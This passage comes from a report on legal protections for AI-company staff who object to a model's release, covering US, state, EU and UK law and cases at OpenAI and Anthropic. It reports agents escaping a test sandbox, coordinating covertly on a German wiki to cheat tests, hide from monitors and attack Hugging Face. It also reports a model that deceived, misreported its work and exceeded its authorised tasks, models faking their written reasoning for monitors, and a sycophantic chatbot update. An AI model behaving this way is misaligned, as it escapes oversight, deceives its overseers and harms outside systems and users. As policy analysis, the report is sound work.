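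In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported it as still pending on 5 November. Another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, failed at about the same time because of a Republican objection (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. The proposed additions described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) were mostly restrictions on chip exports, so it is uncertain whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress passes neither the bill nor the amendment before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

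### Federal power to stop a model

S. 1792 would protect an employee who reports a model but wouldn't give anyone power over the model itself. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Because the power applies to development, it might cover training and some internal use. The evaluator would still struggle to show that a model with a measured failure rate of 0.5% posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk.

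The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published in June 2026. They split the draft into separate bills and in July introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety provisions. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

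Sayidali and colleagues say the original draft shares many of the strengths of Grassley's bill, including protection for both internal and external reports and limits on forced arbitration, but they consider Grassley's bill stronger. It is unclear how much of the draft's protection survived in the FRONTIER Act. The summaries by WLRN and Saxena cover audits, incident reports and penalties, but not whistleblowers.

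The package could also weaken the state laws that staff rely on now. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while preserving general laws that apply to every industry. Trahan's office told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

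An employee in California might lose SB 53's special protection for reports of danger, because it applies only to frontier developers. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would probably remain in force because it is a general law. It could then protect the evaluator in version B if she reported a breach of the new federal safety duties, provided those duties also required the missing assessment. In version A, she could lose her main protection unless the federal law replaced it.

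Trade associations such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft. Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO and other groups criticised its effect on state law, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Under Trahan's version, a state law that protected more staff than the federal one would have a better chance of surviving.

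The federal government has already used an existing power to stop a deployment. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to a model (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It lifted the controls, which covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, around the start of July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The episode shows that officials can quickly end public access to a model if they want to. SB 53 would protect a covered employee in California who reported a catastrophic danger to the Commerce Department, because the department is a federal authority.

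But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign countries and foreign nationals, so they are poorly suited to a case where American staff resume using a model inside the company. She also could not make the department act.

### New York and Illinois

State laws mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Since January 2022, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected employees who report something they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, and it covers former employees and many independent contractors.

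An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer about the problem, and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix it, before she goes to a public body. The evaluator has already told her employer. Neither step is required if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or that her supervisor already knows and won't act. An employee who proves retaliation can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, plus punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully.

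New York's Section 740 would suit version A better than anything in California law, but the evaluator works in California, and New York courts generally expect a connection with work in New York. A colleague with the same job in a New York office could therefore have protection that she lacks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets duties for frontier developers similar to those in SB 53. Its sponsors removed a whistleblower section before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but staff in New York can still report breaches of the act under section 740, because they are breaches of law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

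The version the legislature first passed also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee could have cited that prohibition to argue that a bad deployment decision was a violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties closer to those in SB 53. Penalties now reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

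Illinois is a second exception, which Sayidali and colleagues overlook. Amendments to its general Whistleblower Act, in force since January 2025, protect an employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. She may tell a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. Because the act explicitly covers board members, she avoids the doubt that a California employee faces when writing to a director. Both she and the state's attorney general can sue her employer, but only over the retaliation.

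SB 315, Illinois's frontier AI law, could give staff in Illinois more breaches to report. The FRONTIER Act would replace SB 315 and other laws with federal rules, so those breaches might not remain reportable for long.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has the clearest power to remove a model from use. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

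Staff can reach the AI Office through a secure online channel that it opened on 24 November 2025. They can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may go to the authorities without reporting internally first. If the employer then harms them, it must prove that it had a legitimate reason unconnected with the report.

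The directive also protects people who go to the press if an official report hasn't led to appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects people who go to the press.

The directive covers only breaches of law, not every danger. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an employee can argue that inadequate mitigation is a breach. In version A, an evaluator in Dublin could report that her company had assessed the retrained model with tests that the model recognised as tests, without having to show that anyone had skipped a document.

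This route is much weaker for the evaluator in California, for two reasons. First, EU countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, which an American court is unlikely to enforce against an American employer. She could send the AI Office a report, but she might have no protection if the company found out, and she wouldn't have immunity under US trade secret law. Second, the AI Act governs models that a company places on the EU market. Its recitals suggest that a model can fall outside the Act if it is used only for internal processes and isn't needed to provide a product or service to others. A model that returned only to internal use in San Francisco might therefore be outside the Commission's authority.

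The Commission would probably also act too slowly to intervene during a short pause. It may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider, and before it can require the provider to reduce risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. This process is better suited to a public release, since the model would still be on the market when the Commission decided.

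In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. Internal reports qualify for protection most easily. Reports to a regulator on the government's list, which also includes members of Parliament, must meet a somewhat higher standard, and disclosures to the press must meet a higher one still. A dismissed worker has seven days to ask an employment tribunal to keep her contract in force until the hearing. That is fast enough to be useful, but the tribunal has no power over the model. The UK has no general law that lets a regulator block the release of a frontier model, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary agreements with developers.

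### Members of Congress

Representative Greg Casar and others want to hear directly from laboratory staff, but no federal law gives general protection to private employees who tell Congress that a model is dangerous. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal crime of retaliating against an informant covers reports to law enforcement officers, not to Congress. Protection depends on what the employee reports and where she works. Anthropic's staff are now protected if they tell a member of Congress about suspected fraud on shareholders. Staff of a federal contractor are probably protected if they report a serious danger, and so are staff in New York, where section 740 lists Congress and its members as public bodies.

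The California evaluator is less clearly protected. Section 1102.5 protects testimony about a breach of law to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. A private letter to one representative is less clearly covered, and a warning about a danger that breaks no law even less so. She would be safer if a committee ordered her to appear, because a company can hardly enforce a confidentiality agreement against legally compelled testimony. S. 1792 would remove most of this uncertainty by protecting reports to any member or committee.

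Members' written inquiries have so far obtained little beyond what companies were already willing to publish. On 10 August 2026 Casar asked OpenAI for logs and answers about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by referring him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside reports. Casar (2026) wrote back two days later, calling the reply insufficient and complaining that OpenAI had withheld the logs. He listed unanswered questions, including how often internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year and whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He also wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company had let the evaluations continue both times.

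A safety employee might answer some of those questions from memory. OpenAI's reply gave Casar some new information about poor sandboxing and other security errors, but it came three weeks after he asked, a wait longer than either of OpenAI's two documented training pauses.

A Senate inquiry came closer to the decisions that an overruled employee would want to challenge. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked OpenAI when its board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. He also asked whether the company or the board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations, and requested copies of any rejected ones. The answers would help show whether the committee has ever tried and failed to stop a model. He set a deadline of 24 September, but no reply appears to be public. His first question quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told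 *Time* magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while". The remark reached Congress through the press, but that gave the employee no legal protection.

Casar and Blumenthal wrote as members of the minority party, which can't normally issue subpoenas by itself. Their party will control the committees from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that its planned oversight agenda includes companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan House group, also intends to use its members' industry contacts to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. It could quickly connect an employee with lawmakers who understand the subject, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or give a company orders. A committee could demand the evaluator's test results and question the officer in public, which might persuade a company to wait. If the company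 refused, Congress would have to go to court for the documents or pass a law to stop the model.

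## Warnings from staff who were still employed

Staff at AI companies have objected on safety grounds several times while still employed. Most of these disputes stayed inside the company until someone told a reporter, usually after executives had made their decision. Nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI. None is a formal objection to a model's return to service, but several show how executives weigh a warning from staff against a deadline or a good test score.

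### GPT-4o from launch to return

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the main model in ChatGPT. Two months later, three unnamed employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the launch date. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process". Ayag's summary of the report for the news site Rappler also includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held, who denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff. It isn't clear whether the three employees had complained to a manager before the launch, and nobody appears to have shown that longer testing would have changed the result.

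The next warning is much better documented, because OpenAI described it against its own interest. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that before the launch its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

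OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to choose between favourable measurements and a few testers' impressions. It launched. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and said the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed.

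The testers' warning was fairly vague. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. An executive who heard that a model felt slightly off would have had little to act on. OpenAI nevertheless promised afterwards to treat behaviour such as deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics looked good. The evaluator in the invented example would want to quote this promise, because her model's score has also improved and her objection is mainly an expert's suspicion. But the promise concerned launches, and OpenAI didn't say whether it would apply to a model returning from withdrawal.

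OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some of whom had grown attached to the older model, and within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could keep it. This was a return to service, though OpenAI had withdrawn the model to make way for a newer product, not because of how it behaved. No staff objection to the return is publicly known, but anyone who disagreed would have had little time to say so before the decision was made.

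### Emails about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI didn't notice for more than a week. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* that the agents had turned one of OpenAI's file-sharing services into a message board. They used it to work out together how to cheat on the test, reach the internet and then attack Hugging Face's systems. METR, one of two outside groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

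Two employees had warned top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to messages seen by *The New York Times*. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the *Times* report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The workers said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Two employees also told the paper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that executives had brushed their questions aside or acted on them too slowly.

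According to the report, these employees reached people with the authority to change the tests and got an answer, but the release schedule took priority over their concerns. This differs slightly from the headline, which says that OpenAI ignored them. A better reporting channel might not have helped, since they already had access to the people who could change the tests.

This is one of the better-sourced cases because reporters read the emails, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the workers' word. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, didn't address the emails in the remarks the paper printed. He said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and recognises a need to move faster. The *Times* disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which calls for some care but is hardly a reason to doubt that the emails exist.

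It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach. The report doesn't establish that the emails concerned the test that went wrong. But the agents' plot ran undetected for days, which is the kind of failure the employees described. According to Representative Greg Casar, OpenAI had also let the evaluations continue after its own systems flagged suspicious activity. The outside investigation was not designed to settle the question. Nolan reports that OpenAI set its terms, gave the three investigators a few days on site and limited the inquiry to roughly the week of the July breach. An inquiry that narrow could easily miss emails from the spring.

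Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had a similar experience. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told the *Times* that his team's report of a serious ChatGPT bug stalled in the official bug-reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the bug. His experience suggests that a safety employee may get further by contacting a colleague who knows the system than by using the formal channel, although an informal message leaves a weaker record if the company later retaliates.

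### The German wiki

OpenAI agents had misbehaved in a similar way that spring. Starting in May 2026, they took over DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, and exchanged tips there on cheating on tests and hiding from monitors. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. Researchers from the group Nightingale found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August.

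Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks before the story appeared on 4 September and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at the broader pattern of agent activity, but four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted, according to the Reuters text in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident.

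Nolan reports in *Fortune* that executives pressured employees to keep quiet. The Reuters text describes resistance to a wider investigation, but doesn't quote or paraphrase any employee as having been told to stay silent. Reuters' narrower account is safer to rely on. Nobody seriously disputes the takeover itself, which left thousands of public edits. OpenAI acknowledged it the day after the Reuters story, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency on AI* (2026). The company said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour, and Nolan reports that it planned to publish a reporting framework.

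The people who wanted a wider investigation were not asking OpenAI to keep a model offline, but the scope of an investigation determines what an approver knows when deciding on a restart. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, a week before the Reuters report. If officials had known about the wiki for weeks by then, at least some people in the company knew of a second case of agents coordinating in secret. It isn't public whether the people who approved the restart were among them.

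Regulators knew more than Congress did. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. Representative Pat Ryan of New York complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Casar asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face breach. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI in February of breaching SB 53, told *Fortune* that existing American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. If he is right, an employee in California who told the state that OpenAI was concealing the wiki incident might not have been reporting a breach of law.

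### Complaints about security since 2022

Other warnings took years to have any visible effect. Five people told Reuters that staff had complained about OpenAI's security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that the complaints had gone to top leaders and the board. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The warnings, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, were mostly about theft. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

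In the Reuters report, which appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified those tools, and the changes were not always checked. The sources were worried about attackers getting in, but an unnoticed hole in a sandbox may also let a model out, as happened in 2026.

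OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also reports that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The warnings therefore had some effect, but the reassignment came nearly four years after the first of them and after a major breach. Staff say they told the board, but no account describes the directors ordering a change, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to appeal to a board.

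### What the Axios sources said in November

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most advanced models.

Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports two technical reasons that the sources gave. The first is that in reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for passing tests can also earn rewards by cheating, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including ways that break safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to oversee it, but the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write false reasoning to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. If both are true, a company would be training its models to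 misbehave while losing its best means of noticing. An evaluator who suspected that a retrained model had only learned to look safe would have the same concern.

The sources disagreed about whether the problems could be fixed, so they also disagreed about whether to halt training or keep future models internal. Another option, according to Business Today, was to offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit first and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

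The evidence is broad but not very specific. Two dozen sources across two companies are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. But all of them were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. The published accounts don't describe any case in which a particular employee objected to a particular decision and an executive refused to change it. IBTimes UK points out that the article contains no response from executives to the charge about profit.

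Both companies answered the wider concern. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it could slow down or hold back a model even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a delay in the early training of a recent one. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models within about a week of the article. The article's sources can't take all the credit, because the company must have decided on the training delay before its spokesperson told Axios about it.

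A few current employees have given warnings under their own names. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers who spoke out that night. A senior employee could evidently say this in public, but Hubinger's statement was about the whole industry, not a decision that his own managers had just made.

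### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

An employee worried about catastrophic risk also needs to know which colleagues are responsible for it, and in August 2026 this was disputed at OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

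The two accounts mainly disagree about whether the current arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Constantin published her article without first asking OpenAI for comment, and she concedes in a note on the article that she should have asked.

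The division of work matters more to an overruled evaluator than the label. A model that disables its own monitoring isn't obviously a cyber problem or a biological one, so each specialist leader might consider it someone else's responsibility. The evaluator's objection would then depend heavily on Jain, to whom they all report. That could also help her, because Jain can't pass the question on.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

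Jain spoke publicly about the clearest case in which OpenAI chose caution. The company had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The tests found problems that any behavioural red line would probably cover. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*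 says the *Wall Street Journal* report didn't identify them. The model had improved in other respects, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard.

It is less clear who objected. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, but no account names them or says that they had to argue with anyone, so everyone who saw the results may have agreed. No account says who made the decision either. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates would make it, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

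This case and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggest that OpenAI's launch decisions follow its measurements, though two cases are very few. In 2025 OpenAI launched when the measurements looked good, despite some testers' unease, and in 2026 it held back when the measurements looked bad and researchers raised concerns. The evaluator is in the same position as the 2025 testers, with an improved score and a reason to distrust it. OpenAI has promised to listen to people in that position, but no public case shows it blocking a model because of an expert's doubts when the measurements were favourable.

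The timing may also have made caution easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models about a week earlier, and its agents had already attacked Hugging Face and entered other organisations' systems. Releasing a more deceptive model that October would have been very hard to defend. The Free Press Journal called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI has since treated the decision as a precedent. Infobae reports that in November the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time, and said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

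### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest collective statement by serving staff was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network explained that they wanted to be able to pause if it became necessary.

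An employee risked little by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed, so the letter is weak evidence of what happens to staff who oppose their managers. The signatories addressed their demand to the government and did not contest any decision by either company. The letter may still have had some influence, since Fortune (2026) describes that summer's training pauses as partly a response to these growing concerns. The security incidents were a more immediate cause.

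The letter shows that more than a thousand people in the industry will sign a statement about safety, but no similar statement has appeared about a particular model. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave and helped reverse a board decision within days, so staff can change a company's decisions quickly when enough of them agree. A safety objection usually starts with one or two people who have seen a test result they aren't free to share, which makes gathering 700 signatures much harder.

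### Which warnings become public

These cases can't show how often executives ignore their safety staff, because reporters usually start from a disaster and look for people who predicted it. There is no story if a manager heeds a warning, adds a monitor and nothing goes wrong, or if a manager overrules a warning that later proves mistaken.

The effect can be very large. In an invented example, staff raise 200 warnings and managers act on 150 of them. Of the 50 they overrule, five precede an accident. Reporters uncover four of those five, and only one of the other 195. The public then knows of five warnings, and in four of them managers overruled someone who turned out to be right. The company appears almost never to listen, although its managers acted on three in four warnings, and nine in ten of those they overruled were not followed by an accident. Other numbers would distort the record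 in the same direction, as long as accidents attract reporters.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Staff who fear dismissal, or who would lose shares, may never speak to a reporter, so some overruled warnings stay hidden. Companies also choose which cautious decisions to announce, and OpenAI had good reasons to publicise the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The absence of an accident also does not prove that a warning was wrong. A model that one employee considers dangerous might be used for a year without harm because nobody used it in a situation where it could cause any.

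The concentration of cases at OpenAI may also be misleading, because the company draws more reporters than its competitors, and they look for earlier complaints after each incident. But OpenAI has also had the most known incidents, according to the *Times*, so it may in fact have ignored more warnings. Google and Meta have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, but no comparable account of staff warnings has emerged from either company, perhaps because employees raised none or because nobody asked them.

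Working out how often internal warnings are heeded, or prove right, would require a record of every warning, what management decided, and what happened next. Directors' quarterly summaries contain some of this information, but they would leave out informal remarks. The best-documented warning began as one, when a tester told a colleague that a model felt slightly off.

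## Resignations and dismissals at frontier laboratories

Some safety staff who lose an argument inside an AI company resign and make their case in public. Others are dismissed first. For each departure, the main questions are whether the person raised the concern inside the company, whether it was about a particular model, whether they went to an authority or the public, what they lost as a result, and whether the company changed anything. Departures have clearly changed the contracts that AI companies ask staff to sign, but it is much harder to find one that changed a decision about a model.

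### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI and led its superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after GPT-4o launched. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

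Jan Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he left, and he said his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised. His complaint was about resources, and he did not name any model that OpenAI should have kept offline. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

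On 28 May, 11 days after Leike gave his reasons for resigning, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. His criticism probably added to the pressure for it, though OpenAI had also just begun training its next flagship model and may have wanted a committee anyway. The same day, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, where he could continue his research but could no longer argue his case from inside OpenAI.

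### Daniel Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He told *The New York Times* that he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed.

OpenAI's exit papers included a release with a non-disparagement agreement, which barred departing employees from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar units they had already earned as pay. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who revealed the terms in May 2024, also found that the company's documents let it exclude former staff from share sales. OpenAI was private, and staff could sell their units only in sales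 it organised, so exclusion could leave someone unable to turn their equity into money.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity, which was most of his family's wealth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI. He also kept the equity, though he could not have known then that he would.

OpenAI retreated within days of Piper's first article. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Whistleblowers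 took the agreements to the SEC that summer. In a July letter, available on the website of Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

This is the clearest case of a departure changing a company's behaviour, but the circumstances were favourable. The terms were in writing, a reporter could publish them, and hardly anyone would defend them. OpenAI could also fix the problem by giving up a threat it said it had never carried out. An evaluator who says that a model has learned to recognise tests has none of these advantages.

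### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did little for them, since many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things, with mixed results since:

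1. **No agreements against criticism.** Companies would neither make nor enforce contracts that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish it by interfering with vested pay. OpenAI had conceded most of this two weeks earlier, and Anthropic has since made a similar promise in its RSP. Companies that keep their policies private are hard to check.
2. **An anonymous way to report.** Current and former staff would be able to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. SB 53's anonymous internal process meets part of this, but only for current staff who work on critical safety risks, and without an independent recipient.
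3. **A culture of open criticism.** Staff, including former staff, would be able to raise concerns with the public as well as with official bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets. Some staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this under their own names. Whether it is safe for them is disputed, particularly after three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026.
4. **No retaliation for public disclosure as a last resort.** This would cover confidential information about risks when other processes had failed. No major American developer appears to have agreed to it, and SB 53 doesn't require it. It is also the request most relevant to someone who has already tried every other route.

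The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process, once one existed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the company's anonymous hotline and its new board committee. This response addressed part of the signatories' second request but not their fourth.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

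In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive in charge of product policy. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text for adults, and had raised concerns about child safety. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissal in February. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

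The timing is suspicious because OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objection, but a colleague's complaint could still be genuine. Nobody outside the company has published the evidence for the discrimination claim. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove in a case like this, and that her former colleagues will have noticed. SB 53 would probably not have protected her objection, since a worry about children seeing sexual content is far from a catastrophic risk.

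Of the cases in this section, OpenAI's adult mode comes closest to a reversed deployment decision. Altman announced it for December 2025, and OpenAI postponed it more than once. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely after concerns among staff and investors. Beiermeister's objection may have contributed to that decision, but she raised it while she still worked there. Her dismissal may have had no effect on the decision, or may even have delayed it by removing an opponent of the feature.

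### Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

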